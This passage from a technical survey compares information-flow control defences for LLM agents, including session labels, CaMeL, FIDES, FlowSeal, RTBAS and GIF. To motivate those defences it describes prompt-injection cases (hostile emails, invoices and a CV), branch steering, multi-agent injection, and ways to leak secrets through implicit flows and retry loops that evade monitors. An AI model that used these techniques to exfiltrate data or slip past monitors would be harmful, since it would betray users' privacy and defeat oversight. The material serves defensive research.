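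The agent can't undo a read, so the monitor runs a tool call that would tighten the label only after the agent explicitly agrees to the new restriction. The model makes this decision, so the step doesn't stop an attacker, but it gives the agent a chance to finish its sensitive work before opening a risky document.

### Why everything in the context counts

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) study attacks that spread between agents through files and messages. They call a read "exposed" if it puts a file's contents, or a free-form summary of them, where they can influence the model. A read is not exposed if an ordinary program checks the file and gives the model only something like an error code. Their contaminated model state works like the fluent *untrusted*. An exposed read of an untrusted source begins the state, and only a procedure outside the model can end it.

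The definition doesn't require the text to have had any effect. Zha and Wang say, without proving it, that whether it did is undecidable in general. For a single output, one could at least run the model again without the text and compare the results, which is the idea behind attempts to estimate influence. But influence can be very hard to see. An email might lead Dana's assistant to propose the later of two free hours, and nothing in the message to the supplier would reveal it.

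*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) takes the same approach in a system that runs agents much as an operating system runs programs. The system never drops a label just because the model appears to have ignored part of its context. Labels also stay on messages between agents, so an agent can't remove a label from a piece of text by passing it to another agent.

The model can't clear its own label either. Suppose Dana's assistant reads the stranger's email and concludes that it is harmless. The email was in the context when the model reached this conclusion, so the conclusion is also untrusted. If the program acted on that conclusion, an attacker could get an email cleared by writing one that persuades the model. A second model would have the same problem, because it must read the email too. Its opinion may still be useful evidence, but someone outside the model has to decide how much to rely on it.

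Most emails aren't attacks, and most attacks on leading models fail, so a session-wide label usually restricts an agent that would have behaved properly.

### What the label guarantees

Costa and colleagues state their confidentiality guarantee as explicit secrecy, a property from earlier work on tracking data through programs. Divide all stored data into a public part and a secret part, and write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two versions of the data have the same public part. Run the agent on *d*₁ and let *g* be the combined effect of its tool calls, as a function from stored data to stored data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every *d*₂ with *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂,

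*g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

In other words, if we carry out the same calls on data with different secrets, an outsider sees the same result.

This leaves open the gap noted earlier, that the choice of calls can reveal something. For example, Dana's assistant might have two tools without arguments, `set_busy` and `set_available`, which change a public status page. The assistant reads the private calendar and calls `set_busy`. That tool writes the same word whatever the calendar contains, so explicit secrecy holds. But anyone who looks at the page learns that Dana has an appointment.

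A choice between two tools reveals at most one bit. An attacker who could make the agent call them repeatedly could still encode a secret in the sequence of calls, and a random eight-character password would take about 53 calls. The trusted-action check prevents this if the developer has classified both tools as consequential, because it covers the choice of tool as well as the arguments. It can't stop an attacker from using text to persuade the agent not to take an action. The guarantee also doesn't cover the timing of calls or the size of network packets.

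Read literally, the published definition of explicit secrecy is even weaker, because it treats the arguments the model wrote as fixed parts of *g*. If an agent reads a password and sends it to a stranger, *g* sends that same string even if the data contains a different password, so the two sides match and the definition allows the leak. To rule this out, the definition would have to fix only which tools the agent calls and recompute the arguments from the changed data. The label check doesn't have this flaw, because the message carries the context's secret label and the permitted-flow check blocks it.

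Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, is a stronger property. It requires that an outsider see the same result from two complete runs, one on *d*₁ and one on *d*₂, with the agent making its own choices in each. The status page fails this test because a different calendar would have led to a different call.

A monitor has access to only one run, so it can't determine whether the agent would have made the same call with a different secret. Enforcing noninterference would therefore require the ban on publicly visible calls mentioned earlier, which would block even a notice that Dana dictated word for word before the assistant opened the calendar. Costa and colleagues note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, also enforce only explicit secrecy.

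With a single label for the session, however, the weaker property permits few extra calls. Every argument carries the session's label, so after a secret read the permitted-flow check already blocks any call that sends an argument to an outsider. Only calls like `set_busy`, which have no argument to send, still pass the check. The difference between the two properties matters more when each argument has its own label.

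### Floating labels and label creep

Labels that track what a program has read are much older than language models. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that Clark Weissman described in 1969, recorded the highest classification among the files each job had opened, called the job's "high-water mark", and gave new files from that job the same classification. In 1977 Kenneth Biba described a corresponding "low-water-mark" policy for integrity, under which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's integrity level. In the 2000s, several research operating systems attached a single label to each running process.

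Stefan, Russo and colleagues brought this approach to Haskell with a library called LIO, described in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*. An LIO program has a current label *c*, which protects everything the program has in use. If the program reads data with label ℓ, its current label rises to *c* ⊔ ℓ. The program may write to a destination only if the destination's label is at least as strict as *c*. This "floating" label works much like *L* in the basic planner.

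LIO aims for noninterference, except for leaks through timing or whether the program finishes. After a program reads a secret, it can't write to any public destination, whatever the content. This restriction is workable because LIO lets programmers pass sealed values around without opening them and do sensitive work in a separate context. The basic planner offers neither option.

LIO also has an upper limit on the current label, called the clearance, and blocks any read that would raise the label above it. A similar limit would suit some agents. For instance, while Dana's assistant is writing to a supplier, it may be better for the assistant to refuse to open a stranger's email than to open it and lose the ability to send.

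Label creep is the build-up of restrictive labels until little is still permitted. Stefan and colleagues illustrate it with a website for reviewing conference papers. Alice asks for a list of the papers she has submitted. If the program opens every paper in the database to find hers, its label also picks up the restrictions on Bob's paper, which Alice may not read. The program can then no longer send anything to Alice's browser, including her list, even though nothing has leaked. LIO's solution is to check each paper's label first and open only the papers Alice may read.

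A Haskell programmer can find such a mistake in testing and fix it once, but a language model chooses its reads as it goes and may make an unnecessary one at any time. In tests of a more elaborate planner, Costa and colleagues saw an agent list all the channels in a chat workspace although the user had already named the right one. The list contained untrusted text, so this needless call made the context untrusted. With the basic planner, the agent completed far fewer tasks in three of the four test environments when the policy checks were on.

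### Keeping a list of records

A reader set shows who may see the context but not which document caused the restriction. FlowSeal, a monitor for personal assistants, keeps that information. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* to stop people from tricking an assistant into disclosing private facts during ordinary work, without injected commands. In one of the paper's attacks, someone shares a page of true and false statements about a patient and asks the assistant to delete the false ones. The assistant writes nothing sensitive, but the person can tell from the remaining statements what is true about the patient.

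The patient, or software acting on the patient's behalf, first registers each sensitive record with a list of permitted recipients. FlowSeal then maintains a set *S* of record identifiers. Whenever a tool returns text, the monitor looks for registered records in it and adds them to *S*. Before the assistant writes or shares anything, the monitor works out which records in *S* the recipient *d* may not receive:

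*B* = {*r* in *S* : *d* may not receive *r*}.

If *B* is empty, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, a separate model compares the records in *B* with the proposed text and returns "safe" or "blocked". The patient can also exempt trusted recipients from these checks and ban others from receiving anything.

*B* is empty exactly when *d* belongs to the reader set of every record in *S*, that is, to the intersection of those sets, so the basic decision is the same as with Kravchenko and colleagues' *R*. The extra information helps when *B* is not empty. FlowSeal can ask the patient about particular records, and if the patient approves a recipient, the next check takes the approval into account. A running intersection can't do that, because it doesn't record why a reader was removed.

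The tested version of FlowSeal loses some of this precision because Shim and colleagues put every registered record into *S* at the start. *S* therefore lists what the assistant might know, and the monitor applies its checks even if the assistant has read nothing.

The evaluation covered 105 scenarios, each run three times. In the deletion attack, the assistant disclosed 75.6% of the sensitive items when its only protection was detailed instructions about consent, and 2.3% with FlowSeal. In another attack, which asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared page, disclosure fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless requests with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% under the least restrictive of the other defences.

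Much of this success depends on the second model. When Shim and colleagues replaced its answer with "blocked" every time, which leaves only the labels, the assistant completed none of the harmless requests. When they replaced it with "safe" every time, the assistant completed 79.4% of them, but disclosure in the shared-page attack rose to 24.9%. This was a harsh test of the labels, since every recipient was unknown to the system and the simulated patients never answered requests for permission. Still, the failure to complete any harmless requests with the labels alone is a clear case of label creep. FlowSeal avoids label creep by relying on a model's judgement, and its confidentiality theorem explicitly excludes that model's mistakes.

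### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Many developers know these ideas as rules of thumb. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns users against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent send out the private data.

The trifecta corresponds closely to what Kolluri and colleagues' rule blocks for tools that send data out. The rule allows a call that passes either of the two standard checks, so it blocks a call only if the context contains both untrusted text and something the recipient may not read. It tests for this combination at each call. Willison's warning is about which tools an agent has, so it applies to Dana's assistant from the start. With a session-wide label, the assistant may still write to the supplier until it opens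 the stranger's email.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to do at most two of three things within a session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file.

The rule is still more lenient than the trusted-action check in one respect, because it allows an agent to read strangers' posts and publish replies as long as the agent can't access anything sensitive. An attacker couldn't steal private data from such an agent but could make it publish spam or abuse. The trusted-action check would block every reply after the first untrusted post, including the harmless ones.

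## Separate labels for each value in CaMeL and FIDES

If the whole session has one label, a single email from a stranger restricts everything Dana's assistant does afterwards. A per-variable label applies to one stored value and follows it wherever the agent uses it, so the email's label need not affect a message that doesn't draw on the email. This works only if the planner (the model that chooses the tool calls and the code around it) never reads the email. Once the planner reads it, the label has to cover the whole context again.

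### Planning with names instead of contents

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model, which acts as the planner, takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes work between them and keeps results in variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work as follows:

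1. The planner asks for the latest email and names the variable `$VAR1` for it.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
5. The planner writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary before showing the reply to the user.

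Both the email and its summary have to stay hidden from the planner, because an injected instruction could make the quarantined model copy the attack into the summary. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the output is in the set and pass the chosen category to the planner. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection.

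Hiding text from the planner protects the choice of actions but not the values that the actions use. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and adds that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, although the planner has not read any hostile text.

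### How CaMeL runs a plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL closes this gap with labels. Its planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python before any tool has run. An interpreter, which is software that carries out the program step by step, then calls the tools and the quarantined model. For Dana's request, the program might look like this:

```
calendar = read_calendar("Thursday")
hour = ask_quarantined("Find a free hour", calendar)
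enquiry = read_latest_enquiry()
topic = ask_quarantined("What is this about?", enquiry)
text = "Could we meet on Thursday at " + hour + "?"
send_message(supplier, text)
show_user(topic)
```

The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may receive it (Girrens and Wang, *SPA*, 2026). A value computed from others gets the join of their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function (*CaMeLoT*, 2026) that determines from the tags whether the call may go ahead. In Willison's example, the policy for sending email accepts a known address and prompts the user about an unknown one.

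Translated into our labels, the values in Dana's program are as follows:

| Value | Comes from | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `calendar`, `hour` | Dana's calendar | trusted | only Dana |
| `enquiry`, `topic` | the stranger's email | untrusted | anyone |
| `supplier` | Dana's request | trusted | anyone |
| `text` | fixed words and `hour` | trusted | only Dana |

With a session-wide label, the message to the supplier failed both standard checks. With separate labels, it passes the trusted-action check because nothing from the email went into it, but it still fails the permitted-flow check because the free hour comes from a private calendar. Kolluri and colleagues require only one of the checks to pass, so the assistant can finish everything Dana asked for, in any order. A deployment that requires both would still block the message, but only because of the calendar.

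This precision depends on the interpreter never losing a tag. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserted it into a string template. Programmers often use such templates, and the planner could easily have used one to build `text`.

### Why the planner stays clean, and what it can't do

CaMeL's planner works from Dana's request and the tool descriptions. Tool results go to the interpreter, so *untrusted* and *secret* stay false for the planner's context throughout the task. The quarantined model's context is contaminated, but that model can't call tools.

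Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls stay within a program that the user's request and other trusted information determined in advance. If the program contains an "if" statement, an email can affect which branch the agent takes but can't add a branch.

Hostile text can still reach the planner by other routes. Users may paste it in, and a malicious tool can include it in its description, which the planner reads before any tool runs. CaMeL also lets the planner try again when a program fails, and the error message may depend on data that the failed program read. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL censors these messages to limit the risk, but the censoring has no formal guarantee, and each new attempt still starts with a clean label.

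Another agent can also be the source. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies switched off, and asked them to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and put the summary into its instruction to a notification agent. One database record contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The first two planners never saw it, but the notification agent's planner received it as part of what looked like its user's request and wrote a program that would send an extra email. In a corrected version, values derived from tool results travel in a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read.

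A planner that sees no results can't respond to anything it didn't anticipate. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures on ordinary tasks to this. In some runs, the need for another step became clear only when a result arrived. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates requested and returned data for similar ones, and the fixed program continued anyway. The planner must also know the format of each tool's results in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the formats to the tool descriptions.

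When a user asks an agent to complete whatever is due in a to-do app, the planner can't list the necessary calls before reading the app. It could write a program that covers every possibility, but control-flow integrity offers little protection when the program allows almost any call. In one benchmark task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues saw CaMeL's planner write a loop that included a call to each tool, and the file's text determined which calls ran. Control-flow integrity held because every call was in the program, yet whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. A planted attack succeeded this way in two test runs without policy checks.

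### Hiding and inspecting values in FIDES

FIDES is the more elaborate planner that Costa and colleagues built on their basic one. It chooses its calls one at a time, as in the ordinary agent loop, but the planner doesn't see every result. Each result first passes through a function called HIDE. Let *L* be the label of the planner's context, let *v* be the result and let ℓ be its label. Write ℓ ⊑ *L* if *L* is already at least as strict as ℓ. HIDE then works as follows:

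1. If ℓ ⊑ *L* is false, so that reading *v* would make the context's label stricter, HIDE stores *v* and its label under a new variable name and gives the planner only the name.
2. If ℓ ⊑ *L* is true and *v* is a list or record, HIDE repeats the test for each part, using that part's own label.
3. If ℓ ⊑ *L* is true and *v* is a simple value, the planner sees it.

*L* stays the same in all three cases. When the planner later uses a variable name as an argument, a function called EXPAND replaces the name with the stored value and its label. The choice of tool still has the label *L*, but each argument can have its own label.

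Labelling the fields of an email separately lets the planner receive a trusted date even when the subject line is untrusted. In place of the subject line, it receives a name such as `#read_emails_0.subject`. A policy can also treat arguments differently, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in the body.

HIDE compares each result with the current context, so it hides less as the context becomes more restricted. If the context is already untrusted, the planner sees new untrusted text from a public source directly. Costa and colleagues regard this as equally secure because the context's label already covers such text, and it gives the planner more information. In their experiments, they created variables only for untrusted data, so the planner in that version could have read Dana's trusted but private calendar directly.

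The planner can also call a tool named `inspect` to read a hidden variable. The contents then enter its context, and the context's label becomes *L* ⊔ ℓ. (The published algorithm has no separate rule for this. Treated as an ordinary result, the contents would go through HIDE and back into a variable, so an implementation has to make an exception.) Our formula for the fluent becomes

*untrusted* = (¬*reset*) since *inspect_untrusted*.

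Fetching an email no longer begins the contaminated state, but inspecting it does, and the state then lasts until a reset as before. Kolluri and colleagues, whose agent is based on FIDES, make it reveal every variable once it has read one untrusted variable without the user's endorsement, because hiding the rest no longer gains the agent any freedom. The three designs therefore differ in what contaminates the planner:

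| Design | What makes *untrusted* true for the planner's context |
|---|---|
| Basic planner | Any untrusted tool result |
| FIDES | Inspecting an untrusted variable |
| CaMeL | No tool result, except through an error message before a retry |

### Labels that include a type

FIDES gives its planner a tool, `query_llm`, that calls a quarantined model. The planner can specify the answer's type, and the program running the model then prevents the model from generating any other type. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, whose label includes the type.

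Costa and colleagues order types by how much information they can carry:

Boolean ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A Boolean carries one bit, a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy could therefore allow a consequential action after the planner has read an untrusted Boolean, which can't contain an instruction to forward the mailbox, but refuse it after the planner has read untrusted free text, which can.

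However, the type doesn't record how many answers the planner has read. The join of two Booleans is a Boolean, so a context containing fifty Boolean answers from the same untrusted document has the same type as a context containing one, although the document's author may have controlled fifty bits in the first. Even one bit can do harm if it decides whether to pay an invoice. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their experiments because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them, so the experiments don't measure how well the policy works.

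### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues compare planners on three requests about the user's top three emails:

- **Forward:** send the emails to someone as a Slack message.
- **Summarise:** send a summary of the emails instead.
- **Create an event:** check whether any email asks for a meeting and, if so, add it to the calendar.

The informal policy is that a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. All the emails count as untrusted.

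| Task | Basic planner | Variables only | Variables and a quarantined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Completes the task but breaks the policy | Completes it within the policy | Completes it within the policy |
| Summarise | Completes the task but breaks the policy | Must inspect the emails, which breaks the policy | Completes it within the policy |
| Create an event | Completes the task but breaks the policy | Must inspect the emails, which breaks the policy | Must inspect a yes-or-no answer, which needs a more lenient policy |

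The basic planner always has the emails in its context when it chooses the next call. A planner with variables can forward the emails by passing the name `#read_emails_0` to the messaging tool. It can't summarize emails it hasn't read, so it needs the quarantined model to read them and return the summary in another variable.

The third task takes five calls in FIDES. The planner fetches the emails, queries the quarantined model on whether they contain a meeting request, and inspects the Boolean answer. If the answer is yes, the planner queries the quarantined model again for the details and passes the resulting variable to the calendar tool. The planner never receives the details themselves, but an attacker can still choose the date and the participants. Similarly, a malicious email in the second task can make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. A policy that required trusted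 arguments would prevent both attacks, but also the tasks themselves.

The third task differs from the others because the right calls depend on what the emails contain. To define this, let *D* be the set of possible starting states of the stored data, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of all sequences of tool calls and final answers that complete the task from state *d*. The task is data-independent if a single sequence works for every state, that is, if

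⋂ *S*(*d*) over all *d* in *D* is not empty,

and data-dependent otherwise. The definition works only if a variable's name counts as the argument. In the published algorithms, EXPAND fills in the contents before the call takes place. Read literally, forwarding two different emails would then require two different sequences, and even the first task would be data-dependent.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into these categories. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks that need only variables, 51 that also need a quarantined model, and 20 that are data-dependent. Sixteen of the data-dependent tasks are in the banking and Slack environments, where users often ask the agent to act on something it hasn't read yet.

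Kolluri and colleagues write that a plan in CaMeL cannot depend on tool results. This is true of the program's text, but tool results can still determine which of its branches run. CaMeL's planner could handle the third task by writing "if the quarantined model answers yes, create the event". The tasks it can't handle are those whose possible calls it can't list in advance.

### Attacks within a correct plan

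Girrens and Wang describe an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. When the user asks the agent to pay it, the plan to read the invoice, extract the account number and pay is exactly what the user wants. Per-variable labels mark the account number as untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted payee blocks the payment. The same policy would also block a genuine invoice from a new supplier, because the label records where the number came from, not whether it is correct. Blocking the payment also depends on someone having written that policy for the payment tool. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees require each tool's policy to be correct and complete.

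Garby and colleagues analyzed 144 pairs of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 pairs, the attack required calls that would not normally appear in a program for the user's task, so a fixed plan is usually enough to defeat it. In the other 47, the program for the user's task could itself carry out the attack, so policies matter in these cases.

Labels on arguments miss some attacks altogether. Consider this program:

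```
if ask_quarantined("Is this invoice urgent?", invoice):
    pay(supplier, 5000)
else:
    pay(supplier, 500)
```

The supplier and both amounts come from the planner, so every argument is trusted, but whoever wrote the invoice can still choose between the two amounts. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) introduced the term "branch steering" for attacks such as this one, in which someone changes what the agent observes so that it takes a harmful branch of an approved plan.

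The usual remedy is a program-counter label, which records what has influenced the program's path so far. When the program reaches an "if", the interpreter joins the condition's label to everything inside the branch. Both payments then become untrusted, and the trusted-action check blocks them. CaMeL tracks these dependencies in what *PolicySniff* (2026) calls its strict interpretation mode. But strict tracking and the trusted-action check together also prevent the agent from creating an event in response to a request in an email, unless the policy makes an exception for Booleans.

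Even this tracking can miss a branch that the program doesn't take. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, based on a pattern that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. It works roughly like this, with a secret bank balance:

```
a = True
b = True
if balance > 10000: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_message(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, `a` becomes false and secret. The program therefore skips the change to `b`, which stays true and public. The last line depends only on `b`, so the interpreter allows the message. If the balance is low, `a` stays true and public, `b` becomes false, and the program sends nothing. The outsider learns whether the balance is above 10,000, even though no value labeled secret reaches the messaging tool.

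An interpreter can prevent this by stopping the program whenever a branch that depends on a secret would change a public variable. Here it would stop at the third line if the balance was high. Stopping also reveals information, but only one bit per run. CaMeL's retry loop makes such a signal more dangerous, because the loop is outside the interpreter and nothing tracks it. A program that fails or succeeds depending on one bit of a secret could run again for each remaining bit until it had leaked the whole secret. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, instead checks the complete plan before any tool runs, when it can take both branches into account.

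In FIDES, the context's label partly serves as a program-counter label. Every choice of tool carries it, so the trusted-action check can block a choice that untrusted text may have influenced. But the permitted-flow check covers only the arguments. Suppose the planner has read Dana's private calendar and holds two public web pages in variables. It could send an outsider the first page if Dana is away and the second if Dana is at home. EXPAND gives each page its own public label, so the check passes and the outsider can learn whether Dana is at home. A session-wide label would have blocked both messages. Explicit secrecy permits this leak, and a planner with *n* public variables could reveal log₂ *n* bits in each message.

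### Can one label do the work of many?

In *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back*, Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2018) proved that, for ordinary programs, tracking a whole process with one label can be as precise as labelling each value, though researchers had assumed otherwise for decades. They defined two small programming languages. The fine-grained one labels every value and keeps a program-counter label, while the coarse-grained one has a single floating label, like the Haskell library LIO. They showed how to rewrite any program in either language as a program in the other that behaves the same way, and checked the proofs with the proof assistant Agda. They also derived each language's noninterference guarantee from the other's, though neither guarantee covers what a program reveals by failing to finish.

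Each direction needs one special operation. To imitate separate labels, the coarse-grained language needs an operation that runs part of a program in a compartment. The label can rise inside the compartment but returns to its earlier value afterward, and the result is protected by its own label. LIO calls this operation `toLabeled`. To imitate a floating label, the fine-grained language needs an operation called `taint`, which explicitly raises the program-counter label.

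In FIDES, a call to the quarantined model resembles `toLabeled`, because it reads untrusted text separately and returns a labelled variable. Inspecting a variable resembles `taint`. The basic planner has no compartments, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to match FIDES. The result does suggest that an agent with one label could avoid much of its label creep if it could read risky text in a separate context.

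The theorem doesn't apply to the language model itself. The rewriting relies on knowing which inputs each small step of a program uses, but a model call is a single step that takes the whole context as input, with no source code to divide into smaller steps. Under either system, the model's output therefore gets the join of the labels of everything in its context. Per-variable labels improve on this only by keeping text out of the context.

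Keeping text out of the context also changes what the model does. Vassena and colleagues require a rewritten program to give the same results as the original, but a model that sees `#read_emails_0` may make a different choice from one that sees the email. Costa and colleagues found that planners sometimes confused variable names, and that hiding results led them to complete fewer tasks even with policy checks off.

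Garby and colleagues prove a guarantee that includes model calls. In their small programming language, LLMbda, every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything the program has sent to the model, and any code the model writes runs under that label. Because models choose their outputs partly at random, the theorem concerns probabilities. If two sets of inputs differ only in data that an observer isn't allowed to see, the observer's chances of seeing each result are the same, except for differences in how often the program finishes. The proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, covers every LLMbda program that doesn't use endorsements, including programs the model writes during a run.

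LLMbda thus keeps the session-wide label alongside the separate labels for each value. A program can keep a stranger's email from restricting the main conversation by having the model read the email in a temporary copy of the conversation, then discarding the copy. Only the returned value then carries the email's label.

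## Estimating which parts of the context influenced an action

Session-wide labeling treats everything in the context as an influence on the model's output, and per-variable labeling requires keeping text away from the planner. A third option, permissive propagation, lets the model read everything in one context, which stays contaminated. The monitor estimates which parts of the context influenced each output and joins only those parts' labels. If the stranger's email didn't influence Dana's message to the supplier, the message doesn't need the email's label. Methods for estimating influence differ most in what happens when the estimate is wrong.

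### Generating again from part of the context

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page with the figure of 8.4 million and an untrusted page with a figure of about 8 million. The trusted page is enough to answer the question, but the ordinary join would label the answer untrusted.

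Their procedure needs a label on every document in the context, and it works as follows:

1. The model produces an output *y* from the full context *C*.
2. For a label lighter than the context's own, the program forms the subset *S* of documents that are no more restricted than that label.
3. The program measures how likely the model finds *y* when it has only *S*. If *y* is nearly as likely as before, the label is acceptable, and the program tries lighter ones.
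4. The program chooses an acceptable label, runs the model again on the matching subset, and returns the new output *y*′ with that label. It discards *y*.

Step 3 uses perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text likely. If *y* has *m* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, then

PP(*y*) = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(−1/*m*),

and a label is acceptable if PP(*y* given *S*) − PP(*y* given *C*) ≤ λ. In their agent tests, Siddiqui and colleagues set λ to 0.2. If every token has probability 0.9 with the full context and 0.8 with the subset, the perplexity rises from 1.11 to 1.25 and the label passes. If the probability falls to 0.5, the perplexity is 2 and the label fails.

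The label is sound because the model writes *y*′ in step 4 without the excluded documents in its context, so they can't have shaped its wording. The search in step 3 is a heuristic, and a hostile document could cause errors in it, but these can only make *y*′ a worse answer. If the program instead kept *y* and changed only its label, any such error would give untrusted text a trusted label.

The method makes mistakes fairly often. On questions about pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, when a lighter label was correct, the method found it in 57% of cases with a small Llama 2 model and 39% with a larger one. Of the labels it lightened, 23% were too light with the small model and 19% with the larger one. A lighter label was correct in 20 of 40 short agent conversations. The method found 17 of these with the small model and 19 with the larger one, and made one and two labels too light,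 respectively. When the answer needed the untrusted source, generating without it cut the overlap with the reference answer by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The procedure adds one scoring run and one new generation when there are two labels, but with many labels that don't rank above or below one another, the number of model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

### Screening the context first in RTBAS

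*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence before the model's decision instead of after it. The system divides the agent's history into labelled regions. Before each step, a screener picks the regions that the step seems to need, and the program joins their labels into one label for the step. The program then hides every region more restricted than the step's label, and the model proposes tool calls from what remains. If a proposed call breaks the policy for the step's label, the program asks the user. The tool's result gets the join of its own label and the step's label, so the restrictions carry over to later steps.

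Zhong and colleagues tested two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history, divided into numbered regions, and lists the regions that matter. The other uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it produces each new token. After the agent generates a preliminary response, a small open model processes the history and that response, and a neural network uses the small model's attention scores to predict whether each region matters. Zhong and colleagues trained this network on 40 labelled test cases, and it correctly classified 81% of the regions in held-out data.

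The guarantee is the same as Siddiqui and colleagues', because the model never sees what the screener leaves out. Including too much leads to needless questions for the user, while including too little leaves the model without what it needs for the task.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One other attack succeeded because the hostile text was in material labelled as the user's own. Without an attack, task completion fell by 10% with the model as screener and by 7.4% with the attention screener. The loss was much greater in the Slack environment, where tasks often involve acting on untrusted websites. There, the agent completed 22% of tasks with the model as screener and 33% with the attention screener. Zhong and colleagues skipped every call that would have needed the user's approval, so the agent would have completed more tasks if a user had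 approved the legitimate calls.

They also wrote 37 tasks in which an assistant might disclose private data while shopping, booking flights or making payments. The model screener led to unnecessary questions in 3 tasks and missed necessary ones in 4. For the attention screener, the counts were 6 and 4. The program had hidden the private data, so a missed question did not leak it, but the assistant then tried, for example, to book a flight without the credit card number. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, either screener roughly doubled the time and cost per task.

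### Measuring influence with GIF

Other methods leave the original output in place and estimate what influenced it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure how strongly small changes to a span of text would shift the model's next token. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. GIF considers random noise *U* added to the embeddings of one span, with all other text fixed, and defines the flow from that span as

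*I*(*U*; *Y*),

the mutual information between the noise and the next token *Y*. This is the amount of information that *Y* gives about *U*, and it is zero if the noise has no effect on *Y*.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, so GIF uses an approximation. For a small change *v* to the span, the output distribution moves by about ½*v*ᵀ*Mv*, where the matrix *M* comes from the model's derivatives. If the noise has variance τ, then

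*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ ½ log det(1 + τ*M*) + *o*(τ),

where 1 is the identity matrix and *o*(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. Štorek and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. The bound holds as the noise becomes vanishingly small, and it doesn't cover replacing one sentence with a different one.

GIF needs the model's internals, the full prompt and the position of the output in question. It returns a score for each span of the prompt. In one example, an applicant's CV contains an injected sentence instructing a hiring agent to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the injected sentence, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the prompt.

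To test GIF's ranking, Štorek and colleagues counted how many of the highest-scoring tokens came from the known injection. With the top 50 tokens on AgentDojo, about 91% of the time a run in which the attack succeeded had a higher count than one in which it failed, compared with 84% for their version of RTBAS's attention scores. With the top five tokens, the figures were 75% and 56%. On a benchmark of privacy leaks, GIF reached only 75% even with 50 tokens. A deployed monitor doesn't know where the injection is, so these figures measure how useful the ranking is, not how often a monitor would be right. In practice, GIF passes the top spans to a second model, which allows or denies the action.

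The internals can come from a model other than the agent's own. When Štorek and colleagues replaced GPT OSS 120B with a scoring model 200 times smaller, detection hardly changed.

### Calibrated misses in Sightline

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence from attention but also controls how often the estimate misses. It takes a recorded model call whose prompt has marked slots, such as a user's query or a retrieved document, and reports which slots the output used. A slot counts as used if the output reflects its content or if its content determined a decision. Sightline runs the model once over the recorded text, measures how much each part of the attention mechanism attends to each slot, and combines the measurements into a score. It learned the combination from labelled examples, because a model may attend heavily to a slot without using it.

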